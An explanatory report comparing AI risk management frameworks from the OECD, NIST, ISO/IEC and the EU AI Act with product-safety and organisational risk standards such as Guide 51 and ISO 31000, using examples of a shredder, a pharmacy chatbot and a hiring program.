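# How AI risk management frameworks correspond to established safety and risk standards

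## Two families of risk standards and their vocabulary

Risk management is the organised effort to find out what could go wrong, judge how serious it would be and act on the answer. International standards set out its methods, and many of them come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the 2020s, governments, standards bodies and AI companies began to publish their own documents on managing AI risks. These documents take a good deal from the older standards, sometimes keeping the original terms and sometimes using new ones.

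The established standards belong to two families. Product-safety standards address whether a product (a saw, an infusion pump, a lift) may harm people. Organisational risk standards address anything that may affect an organisation's objectives, such as an injured customer, a bankrupt supplier or a chance to enter a new market. Both families use the terms "risk assessment" and "risk evaluation" and describe a loop of assessing and acting, but they differ in whose losses they put first.

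### The layers of product-safety standards

The product-safety family starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO and IEC wrote mainly for committees that draft standards. It contains the definitions and the procedure that a committee should follow whenever a standard touches on safety, whatever the product. The 2014 text, the third edition, is still current. ISO/IEC completed a review of it in July 2025 and confirmed it.

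The guide recommends building standards in layers, so that each specialised standard covers only its own subject and refers to a broader one for the rest. Basic safety standards set out concepts and requirements for a wide range of products. Group safety standards cover several products, or a family of similar ones, that concern more than one committee. Product safety standards cover one product or product family. ISO and IEC use that term only for this narrowest layer, although people commonly use it for all three. Many other standards contain some safety clauses among other material, and the guide applies to those clauses too.

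Manufacturers work with the standards below the guide. ISO 12100 gives general principles for designing safe machinery, including techniques for assessing and reducing risk. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, including software that is itself a medical device (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electronic system or its software working correctly at the right moment. For example, a controller stops a factory press when a hand crosses a light beam. The standard also grades how dependable such a function must be, using a scale of safety integrity levels.

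Each drafting committee must decide who will assess the risks. If the hazards are specific and known, the committee can assess them itself and write the result into the standard as a requirement, which manufacturers meet to show that they comply with the law. Otherwise, manufacturers assess the hazards they find in their own products, and ISO/IEC name ISO 12100 and ISO 14971 as standards to work from. The AI documents mostly take the second approach, supplying a method and leaving developers to find the hazards.

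### The Guide 51 process

A household paper shredder illustrates the vocabulary and the steps. Its rotating cutters are a hazard, which ISO/IEC define as a "potential source of harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The cutters remain a hazard even when the machine is unplugged in a locked cupboard and nobody is in danger. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, as when a small child plays beside a shredder left switched on. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, as when the child pushes a finger into the feed slot and the paper sensor starts the motor. Risk, in this family, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm.

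The manufacturer first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else the product may affect. Consumers are vulnerable if their age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information puts them at greater risk. This step strongly affects the shredder's assessment, because the same machine may stand in a print room with trained staff or in a family's living room.

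The next two terms are intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use in line with the information that comes with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood habits of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children and elderly people. Feeding in a few sheets of paper is the shredder's intended use. A manufacturer can predict that someone will misuse it by reaching in to clear a jam with the power on, or that a child will experiment with the slot. ISO and IEC acknowledge that many suppliers feel customers do not use products as they should, but still tell suppliers to design for known behaviour.

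After identifying the users and uses, the manufacturer lists each hazard and the foreseeable hazardous situations and events at every stage, from installation through operation, maintenance and repair to disposal. The later stages involve hazards that a demonstration of the working machine would not reveal. For example, a repairer may touch live parts, or an owner may oil the cutters with a flammable spray that a spark from the motor can ignite.

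The next step is to estimate the risk from each hazard separately. Of the two components of risk, severity is easier to estimate for the shredder, since the worst outcome is the loss of a finger. Probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm once it has begun. In a home, that means asking how often children are near the machine, how easily a small finger fits the slot, and whether an adult could cut the power in time. The guide warns that few accidents, or none, do not necessarily imply a low risk.

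In risk evaluation, the manufacturer compares the estimate with the tolerable risk, the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. It gives no number for this level but lists considerations: society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as suitability for purpose and cost. ISO and IEC call for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a further improvement affordable, so a shredder that passed twenty years ago might fail today, even with the same cutters.

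The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product can still carry some risk. Because the public tends to think "safe" means free of all risk, the guide advises writers to avoid the word where they can and to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

If the risk is above the tolerable level, the manufacturer has to reduce it, and Guide 51 fixes the order in which to try the available measures:

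1. Inherently safe design changes the product so that the hazard disappears or the risk falls. A feed slot too narrow for a child's finger, set well away from the cutters, is of this kind.
2. Guards and protective devices come in where design cannot reasonably do enough. In the shredder, a switch can cut the motor whenever someone removes the bin.
3. Information for users comes last: a warning symbol by the slot, and a line in the manual about children and loose clothing.

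The guide ranks the measures this way because a built-in property is likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. It therefore forbids using information as a substitute for the first two kinds of measure. Once the product is in use, employers and users can add measures such as training, supervision or protective equipment, though a workplace usually offers more scope for these than a home.

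The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk. The manufacturer compares it with the tolerable level and repeats the process if it is still too high or if a measure against one risk has created another. For instance, a narrower slot may jam more often and lead more people to reach inside. The shredder will always have some residual risk, if only because a necktie is thin enough to enter the paper slot.

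Validation is the last step in the Guide 51 process. Standards should include guidance on validating the effectiveness of the risk reduction measures, for example through test methods. A tester might push a probe the size of a child's finger into a shredder's slot and see whether it reaches the cutters. Standards should also include guidance on validating the risk assessment procedure that the manufacturer followed and the documentation of its outcome. Documentation has no separate step in Guide 51 and is validated as part of this one, so a manufacturer with a harmless shredder but no record of how it reached that result would not have completed the process.

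### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is the central document of the organisational family. It applies to any organisation and any type of risk, and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. The standard contains a risk management process, a set of principles, and a framework that top management uses to build risk management into how it runs the organisation.

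ISO's risk management process has three stages: setting the scope, context and criteria; assessing risk; and treating it. The organisation also consults the people concerned at every step, monitors and reviews how the process is working, and records and reports the results. ISO notes that the process is often described as sequential but is iterative in practice.

The shredder's manufacturer illustrates how far this differs from Guide 51. Its managers first set the scope, which could be the whole business or the launch of one new model. They then describe the external context (law, markets, customer expectations) and the internal context (strategy, culture, staff, data). Last, they set risk criteria, which define the amount and type of risk the company may take relative to its objectives. To do so, they have to decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to count several risks in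 combination, and how much risk the company can bear.

These criteria serve the same purpose as tolerable risk in Guide 51. Tolerable risk is based on the values of society, whereas ISO 31000 criteria should reflect "the organization's values, objectives and resources" and take into account its obligations and the views of stakeholders. A company using ISO 31000 may well set a strict limit on injuries, and the law may require it to, but the process would also allow a looser one.

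The first of the three parts of risk assessment is risk identification, in which the managers look for anything that might help the company achieve its objectives or prevent it from doing so, whether or not the source is under its control. Examples include an injured child, a shortage of motors and the possibility that new privacy rules will raise demand for shredders. Risk analysis then examines causes, likelihood, consequences, existing controls and how much confidence the estimates deserve. The term can confuse people who move between the two families, because "risk analysis" includes hazard identification in Guide 51 but starts after identification in ISO 31000. ISO also acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining several techniques.

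Risk evaluation compares the results with the criteria. The managers may then do nothing further, keep the existing controls, analyse the risk more closely or consider ways to treat it. They may also reconsider the objective, for example by dropping the household model.

In risk treatment, an organisation chooses an option, carries it out, checks whether it worked, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk further and repeats the check. It can avoid the risk by giving up the activity, take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through contracts or insurance, or retain it by informed decision. ISO asks the organisation to weigh the benefits of these options against their costs and disadvantages, in light of its objectives, obligations and stakeholders' views,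 and does not rank them.

ISO 31000 does not rank its treatment options, so insurance that pays for recalls and lawsuits counts as a legitimate treatment because it reduces the company's losses. Insurance does not protect the child's finger, and Guide 51 does not count it as a risk reduction measure. An AI document that borrows ISO 31000's list of treatment options therefore permits responses that a product-safety engineer would not count as making anything safer.

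### The AI documents

The newer documents include two frameworks from 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, set out one with four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The NIST framework is meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

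ISO/IEC 23894, or ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is the AI version of ISO 31000. It follows the older standard clause by clause and adds guidance where AI seems to need it. For some principles, it states only that there is no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. A note warns that safety-related standards, unlike these two, use "risk" only for negative outcomes, and that this difference often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work.

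The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law that requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout each system's life. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which the developers of the most capable models state which severe risks they watch for and which safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a given level of ability.

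Kapusta and colleagues, who propose an assurance process for the US Department of Defense, observe that much of the literature on safety and risk could apply to AI systems, but that people working on AI often ignore it. They add that much of this literature was not written for risks without direct physical harm to people.

### Legal force and current editions

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but the law can also give a voluntary standard legal weight. In the EU, if a manufacturer follows the European version of ISO 12100 or ISO 14971, the product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A manufacturer who does not follow it must show compliance by other means. Certification is a separate process in which an outside body confirms that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, so a document that contains only guidance cannot be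 used for certification.

| Document | Legal force | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | None for manufacturers; guidance mainly for standards committees | No |
| ISO 12100, ISO 14971 | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity in EU law | Assessors usually check them as part of a product's approval or a wider quality audit |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary; contracts and sector rules often call for it | Yes, for components and systems |
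| ISO 31000 | Voluntary guidelines | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary requirements | Yes, for organisations |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The provider or an outside body assesses high-risk systems, depending on the system |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Company policy; some laws now oblige large developers to publish one | No |

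Two of these documents are under revision. One is ISO 31000, whose 2018 edition ISO confirmed in 2023 and now lists as due for revision. Work on the new text began on 11 October 2024, according to the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Risk management*. Comments on the committee draft of the third edition, ISO's *Risk management*, closed on 1 March 2026, according to ISO's timetable. The 2018 edition stays in force until the new one replaces it.

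The NIST framework is changing for political as well as technical reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general. The draft keeps the names of the four functions.

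## How the OECD's four steps line up with the product-safety process

The OECD introduced its four steps in *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), a report on how the people and companies behind an AI system can answer for what it does. The report draws the steps from NIST's framework, ISO 31000, the OECD's own due diligence guidance and other documents. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean the process by which a business identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for harm linked to its operations, products and business relationships.

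Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to offer customers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In the Define step, the chain settles the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risk. It might limit the chatbot to non-prescription medicines and decide how many wrong answers about doses would be too many. The OECD also includes in this step the applicable AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, and the parties involved in each phase of the system's life. Those parties include the company that trained the underlying model, the pharmacists who take over when the chatbot fails, and the customers.

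The Assess step involves identifying and analysing what could go wrong, then evaluating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The OECD calls for this at the individual, aggregate and societal levels, and points out that small risks can add up to a larger one. A chatbot that slightly overstates the safe dose of a painkiller may not harm most customers, but over a million conversations it will probably give that answer to somebody with a damaged liver.

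Treating a risk means stopping, preventing or mitigating the harm, with measures that match its likelihood and scope. The chain could refuse all questions about children's doses, or pass them to a pharmacist. Govern runs alongside the other three steps. It involves building a culture of risk management in the organisation, monitoring and reviewing the process, documenting it, and communicating and consulting on the results.

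The OECD wants organisations to follow these steps in every phase of the lifecycle: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The chain would therefore assess risks when it chooses training data and again once customers are using the chatbot. Guide 51 describes the life stages of a physical object, none of which resembles data collection.

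### Matching the steps with Guide 51

A 2026 OECD glossary lists Guide 51 under only one of the four steps, Assess. The table marks that match "OECD". It marks the others "inferred" because they rest on comparing the contents of the two processes.

| OECD step | Nearest step in Guide 51 | Left over on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Identify the users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse (inferred) | OECD: AI principles, and the parties involved in each phase of the lifecycle. Guide 51: an explicit duty to predict misuse. |
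| Assess | Identify hazards, estimate each risk and evaluate it against the tolerable level (OECD for the step as a whole; the division into three is inferred) | OECD: aggregate and societal levels. Guide 51: hazardous situations and events as separate items, and a separate estimate for each hazard. |
| Treat | Reduce the risk (inferred) | OECD: measures in proportion to likelihood and scope. Guide 51: a fixed order of measures, and a check of the residual risk. |
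| Govern | Validate the measures, the procedure and the documentation (inferred, and only a partial match) | OECD: organisational culture, consultation and continuing review. Guide 51: tests of whether a risk reduction measure works. |

The OECD's Assess and Treat steps match the product-safety process most closely. In both processes, someone works out what could go wrong, judges how serious it is and then acts on that judgment. The main difference is that Guide 51 covers in three separate steps what the OECD includes in Assess.

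The OECD's Define step is a looser match because it includes the risk criteria, which Guide 51 introduces only at risk evaluation, as the tolerable level of risk. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, is closer to the OECD here. It requires manufacturers to write their criteria for acceptable risk into the risk management plan before they know the estimates, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit the result.

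Govern is the weakest match. It mostly concerns how an organisation runs itself, which is largely outside the scope of Guide 51, a guide to safety clauses in standards. Both processes include documentation. Both also use the word "validation", but for the OECD it is a lifecycle phase in which developers check a model, while in Guide 51 it applies to the risk reduction measures. The pharmacy chain could validate its chatbot in the OECD's sense by showing that it answers 97% of test questions correctly, without ever testing whether the transfer to a pharmacist works when a customer mentions liver disease.

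*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for planning the development of high-risk AI through a series of quality checkpoints, similarly matches the OECD's steps to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It summarises the standard as risk analysis, evaluation and control, repeated until the residual risk meets the criteria in the plan, and treats the OECD's first three steps as covering that process. But under ISO 14971, if the residual risk is still unacceptable and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may compare the risk with the device's medical benefit, a decision that the OECD's four steps don't include.

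### The OECD's comparison of frameworks

The OECD grouped so many documents under four headings because its Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability feared that a growing number of incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more complex and costly, and therefore harder to enforce. For example, a developer selling in Europe, Japan and the United States might have to document the same risk three times, using different terms each time.

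The group planned to start by mapping existing standards and guidelines to the four steps. It would then compare their concepts and terms and look for gaps. In later stages, it would turn the results into advice on due diligence, examine certification schemes and produce an online tool for comparing frameworks.

The OECD published the mapping in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023). Interoperability means that work done under one framework can count towards another. The paper compared frameworks including NIST's, ISO/IEC 23894 (which extends ISO 31000), and Article 9 of the EU AI Act (on risk management) as it stood in 2023, before the law was final. Its main finding is that all the frameworks follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. Functional equivalence would mean that a company that had followed one framework had in effect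 followed another, and the OECD found this only in some cases.

According to the OECD's later summary in *Steering AI's Future* (2025), the frameworks differ in their order of operations, target audience, scope of risk and terminology, but generally pursue the same outcomes through roughly the same process. Most of the differences concern the Govern step.

Elia and colleagues report from the 2023 paper that NIST's framework and the ISO standards map closely to the four steps. Unlike them, the AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and concentrates its requirements on high-risk systems. It also seemed to lack some elements of Govern, namely consulting stakeholders and making risk management part of an organisation's culture. The closest equivalent in the Act is the quality management system it requires providers to have.

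The OECD drew on NIST's framework and ISO 31000 to write the four steps, so a later comparison was likely to show that the NIST and ISO documents fit them well. Their close fit is therefore only limited evidence that the processes are similar. The AI Act, which the OECD does not name among its main sources for the steps, fitted less well. The project was also looking for common ground, since its goal, according to OECD slides for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed meeting on internet policy, was to enable international interoperability "by identifying common guideposts". The fit is still some evidence of similarity, because the OECD could hardly have drawn one outline from both NIST and ISO if they had described quite different processes.

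According to its abstract, the paper analyzes AI risk management frameworks, and Guide 51 is not one. The OECD's later guidance is more direct evidence for the product-safety side.

### The glossary and tables of the 2026 guidance

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) tells companies how to apply due diligence to AI. It covers suppliers of data and other inputs, developers, and businesses that use AI systems. The guidance has its own sequence of steps, starting with policies and management systems, then identifying and assessing harm. For companies that already follow another framework, it includes a glossary of matching terms and a table of related provisions at the start of each step.

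Each glossary entry gives the OECD's term, other frameworks' terms for it, and its meaning in the guidance. The OECD lists "identify", "map" and "scope" as counterparts for Define, and "manage" and "cease, prevent, mitigate and remedy" for Treat. Monitoring and review has its own entry, where the OECD notes that it is a distinct step in ISO 31000, while NIST includes it in a broader step on internal governance. Govern has no entry, although the OECD found most of the differences in that step.

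In its entry for Assess, the OECD groups Guide 51 with NIST's framework, ISO 31000 and IEEE 7000 (an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design) as documents that call this step "measuring or evaluating". That is accurate for NIST's framework, which has a function called Measure. But Guide 51 and ISO 31000 call the whole step risk assessment, much as the OECD does, and use "risk evaluation" only for its last part.

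AI developers may be especially prone to this mistake, because in AI work "evaluation" usually means testing a model. If the pharmacy chain ran a large set of medical questions through its chatbot and recorded the score, it would have done only part of the risk estimation step in Guide 51. Risk evaluation begins when the chain asks whether the estimated risk to its customers is tolerable.

"Identify" causes a similar difficulty. In the glossary, it corresponds to Define and means a broad search for the parts of a business where risks are most likely. In the 2023 report, as in ISO 31000, identifying what could go wrong is part of assessment. If the pharmacy chain followed the glossary, it could think hazard identification in Guide 51 means choosing which products to look at, when it means listing the hazards of each product.

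The OECD handles such differences by defining its terms broadly. It acknowledges that an assessment may concern trustworthiness objectives, a company's involvement in a harm, or risks to the company itself, and states that Assess "can include all of these aspects". This breadth is reasonable in guidance that has to work alongside many other frameworks, but it allows two companies to say they have assessed their risks even if one studied the danger to patients and the other studied the risk to its own profits.

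The tables point to specific provisions. The tables for the first two steps have 18 rows each, including laws, voluntary codes, national guidelines and standards. The OECD cautions that this material is "not an equivalency framework", because the expectations in the other documents may vary in scope and nature.

The OECD's entries vary in how much text they cover. For the first step, on policies and management systems, the OECD lists one article of South Korea's AI law but clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which contain all of that standard's main requirements. The entry for Singapore's AI Verify testing framework runs from item 1.1.1 to item 9.6.3, a range that includes the safety items the OECD lists again under the second step. An entry this broad shows a company that the document covers the subject but hardly helps it find the relevant passage.

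Documents in the same table may have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act appear together in both tables, but a European Commission document that Elia and colleagues quote describes the standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act".

The glossary and the tables also differ on NIST. The glossary matches Assess to NIST's Measure function, but the table for the second step, "Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts", lists all five categories of Map, two from Govern and none from Measure. Both choices are defensible, because what Guide 51 calls risk estimation falls partly under Map, where NIST asks organisations to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and partly under Measure, where it asks them to apply metrics and tests. A company that relied on the table alone would miss the testing under Measure.

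The tables for the first two steps omit Guide 51, ISO 12100 and ISO 14971, although hazard identification and risk estimation would belong in the second. The risk standards they do list come from the organisational family or from work on AI.

The advice below the tables nevertheless contains product-safety ideas. The OECD suggests that developers consider both the intended purpose of a system and its "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse", which is very close to the wording of Guide 51. The OECD also recommends thresholds for risk tolerance, though it places them among company policies in the first step. It refers companies to the laws and standards of sectors such as healthcare, manufacturing and aviation, where product-safety standards are in daily use. Someone who searched only the tables for Guide 51 would underestimate how much the guidance draws on product safety.

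### NIST's crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework with those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI framework and three standards: ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard on assessing the impact of AI systems.

Crosswalks work at a finer level than the OECD's four steps. NIST divides its functions into numbered categories and subcategories, and ISO and IEC number the clauses of their standards. Compilers make a crosswalk by finding passages on the same subject and listing their numbers side by side. A company that has documented its work under one system can then look up where it might reuse that work under the other.

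Some provisions have no counterpart. For example, the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 lists no NIST equivalent for clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, although the OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists this activity first in its description of the standard's risk management process.

NIST covers consultation despite the gap in the crosswalk. Its Govern function has a category on engaging with the people involved in or affected by an AI system, which includes collecting feedback from outside the development team. The OECD's glossary also lists engaging with affected stakeholders among the actions that NIST expects under Manage. The gap probably exists because ISO/IEC 23894 treats consultation as one activity that accompanies the whole process, while NIST spreads it over several functions, so no single NIST provision corresponds to the clause. A gap in a crosswalk therefore does not establish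 that the other document omits the subject, but it is a reason to search that document.

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 links a standard that allows certification to a framework that does not. A certificate would show that auditors had found the pharmacy chain's management system in order, but nobody would have checked whether the chain had achieved the results described in the matching NIST subcategories.

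Some papers compare more than two documents at a time. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), for example, sets out to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act in a single taxonomy. Combining separate crosswalks is riskier, because partial matches do not carry over from one table to the next. The OECD's glossary puts Guide 51 under the same heading as NIST's Measure function, and NIST matches its functions with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Together, these links do not establish that a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has carried out a Guide 51 risk assessment. Each link might rest on a different part of the Measure function, in which case Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 42001 need not overlap there.

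### What a shared heading proves

When two documents have matching headings, they cover the same subject, usually at a similar stage of the work. This can help a compliance department avoid duplicate paperwork, but it is weak evidence that the documents require the same thing, and the evidence gets weaker as the headings get more general.

The four steps are general enough to cover risks that have nothing to do with safety. An importer worried about exchange rates could define its exposure, assess how far the currency might move, treat the risk with a forward contract and govern the process through a finance committee. Fitting the four steps therefore does not prove that a framework protects people.

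In a more realistic case, the pharmacy chain defines its criteria, finds that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to people with liver disease, and adds a line under every answer telling customers to ask a pharmacist. It records the decision and reviews complaints each month. The chain has done something under all four OECD headings, and the warning is an attempt to mitigate the harm.

Under Guide 51's order of measures, the same response would fail if the chain could reasonably have done more than warn people. It could remove dose advice from the chatbot, or block such advice until the customer answers a question about liver disease. The chain would also have to compare the remaining risk with the tolerable level. The heading "Treat" does not show either requirement. It also does not show a difference among the AI documents, since NIST, like ISO 31000, also lets an organisation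 transfer or accept a risk.

A company can also satisfy the product-safety process without satisfying the OECD's. Suppose the chain redesigns the chatbot, tests every safeguard and reduces the risk to customers to a tolerable level. The workers who labelled its training data may still have been underpaid or exposed to disturbing material. OECD due diligence covers this harm because it includes business relationships, but the harm is not a hazard of the product. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), which proposes a method for managing the root causes of AI risks, notes a similar limit in safety assurance cases. These are the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe, and they do not fully cover legal, economic or reputational risks.

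A more informative crosswalk would state in each row whether the two provisions require the same thing, one contains the other, or they only overlap. It would also record who has to act, whose harm counts and what result completes the step. In the row for Treat, the OECD's result would be a response in proportion to the risk, and Guide 51's would be a tolerable residual risk. The pharmacy chain could then see that its warning might be enough for the OECD's step but not for Guide 51's.

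## What each side means by risk, hazard and harm

Two frameworks may both have the heading "Assess" but require a company to look for different things, because they define risk differently. They differ on whose losses count, whether benefits belong in the assessment, and whether harm includes violations of rights as well as injury and damage.

### Four definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. These can include health, safety and environmental goals as well as financial ones, according to ISO's vocabulary guide, Guide 73 (quoted in Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, a survey for the OECD). An injury to a customer therefore counts if safety is one of the organisation's aims, or if the injury gets in the way of another aim. ISO/IEC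 23894 adopts this definition for AI. In it, ISO/IEC describe the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value, and also tell organisations to look at how their AI systems may affect privacy, fairness and human rights.

ISO 14971 and the EU AI Act share Guide 51's definition of risk, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024), a presentation for the European Commission, aligns the Act's definition with Guide 51 and contrasts it with definitions based on uncertainty. The Act does not define harm, but it covers more than the injury and damage in Guide 51. It requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, and the OECD reads it as also covering immaterial harm, including psychological and societal harm.

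NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the first version of its AI framework, defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good, bad or both. For bad consequences alone, it gives a second definition that combines the magnitude of the harm with its likelihood, and this is almost the same as the product-safety definition. The OECD's glossary groups NIST with ISO 31000 because both include good outcomes, but they differ on whose losses count. NIST includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, whether or not it affects the organisation's objectives.

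The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, the basis of its due diligence advice, treat risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts linked to a company's business relationships. The OECD calls this approach "outward-facing". Companies use both severity and likelihood to decide which risks to address first, although severity is not part of the definition.

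| Definition | Whose losses count | Are benefits part of risk? | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's | Yes | Anything that affects its objectives |
| Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | Those of anyone the product may harm | No | Injury, ill health, damage to property or the environment |
| EU AI Act | Those of people and the public | No | Harm to health and safety, fundamental rights and other public interests, including immaterial harm |
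| NIST | Anyone's, including the organisation's | Yes | Any negative impact, including on civil liberties |
| OECD guidelines | Those of people, the environment and society | No | Adverse impacts on human and labour rights, the environment and consumers, among others |

### A hiring program under each definition

Suppose a retailer builds a program that ranks job applicants and saves €2 million a year in recruiters' time. Each year, 4,000 qualified people over 50 apply. The program shortlists 20% of them, compared with 30% of equally qualified younger applicants, so about 400 older applicants miss an interview because of the bias. The retailer's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost €3 million. An insurer may lawfully cover that cost and offers to do so for €200,000 a year.

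If the retailer uses ISO 31000 and its objectives are cheap recruitment and steady profits, it records the saving as a positive effect and the lawsuit as an expected cost of €150,000 a year. If it buys insurance, it replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium and is still €1.8 million ahead. The 400 applicants appear in its records only as people who might sue or complain in public. If management had made equal treatment an objective, the retailer would have to record each unfair rejection as a failure to meet that objective. The standard's definition of risk allows either record, depending on the objectives management chose.

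Under Guide 51, the saving and the insurance don't count, and neither does most of the harm to applicants. A missed interview is not an injury, and losing a possible wage is not damage to property in the ordinary sense. The retailer might record the effect of repeated rejection on applicants' health, though it would struggle to trace an illness to the program. It could therefore have almost nothing to record, even though the guide was written to protect people.

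Under the AI Act, the discrimination is the risk, and Evas gives recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The retailer would record that the program cuts a qualified older applicant's chance of an interview by ten percentage points and that harm to the group is practically certain. It would then have to judge the severity of that harm. A risk register based on ISO/IEC 23894 might contain none of this. Josep Soler Garrido of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, who presented alongside Evas, listed the definition of risk as one of the points on which ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the Act.

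Under NIST's definition, the retailer records both the saving and the harm to applicants. NIST also calls for AI to be compared with a human baseline when it replaces human work. If the retailer's recruiters had shortlisted only 15% of qualified older applicants, the program would give 200 more of these applicants an interview each year, and scrapping it would make the discrimination worse. Frontier developers make a similar comparison when they discuss marginal risk.

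This is a good reason to compare the program with the alternative, but the retailer can do that without counting benefits as part of risk, by estimating the harm to applicants with and without the program. Adding the €2 million saving to that estimate is harder to defend, because the retailer gets the money and the applicants bear the loss. NIST does not tell companies to subtract one from the other, but it lets them set their own risk tolerance, so the retailer could record the bias accurately and still accept it.

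Under the OECD guidelines, the 400 applicants are the main entry, and the insurance does not help them. Once the program is in use, the discrimination is an actual impact and no longer just a risk, so the OECD expects the retailer to stop it and help put it right. If a recruitment agency ran the program for the retailer, the retailer would still have to record the harm, because it has a business relationship with the agency.

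### What the OECD means by an AI hazard

Guide 73 defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", almost exactly as Guide 51 does, so the two older families agree on this term. The OECD uses "hazard" to mean something else.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be any of four kinds:

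- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Its nearest equivalents in Guide 51 are the hazardous event and the hazardous situation, since it is not a source of harm. But a hazardous situation involves exposure to a hazard, and the OECD definition does not require exposure. A biased hiring program that the retailer has finished but not yet used could be an AI hazard, even though no applicant has encountered it.

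A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's experts at first put near misses in their own category, between hazards and incidents. In an example from Perset and colleagues, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If a car fails to stop at a junction, the event is a near miss if nobody is harmed and an incident if somebody is. The experts later merged near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to tell how close an event had come to causing harm.

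The merger also removed a useful distinction. The earlier definition covered only harm avoided by circumstance, not harm that a safety measure had prevented. It would include a car running through a junction that happened to be empty, but not a car that its emergency brake stopped in time. The second event gives the manufacturer evidence that the brake works, yet both could count as AI hazards under the OECD's current definition.

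Perset and Aranda add that AI hazards include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, as well as elements of a system's design, training and operating context. Poor training data, an example from the 2023 survey, is close to a hazard in the Guide 51 sense. The OECD's definition is closest in wording to a hazardous event or situation, but its notes extend it to sources of harm, near misses and risks, so no single Guide 51 term can replace "AI hazard".

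### Effects on incident statistics

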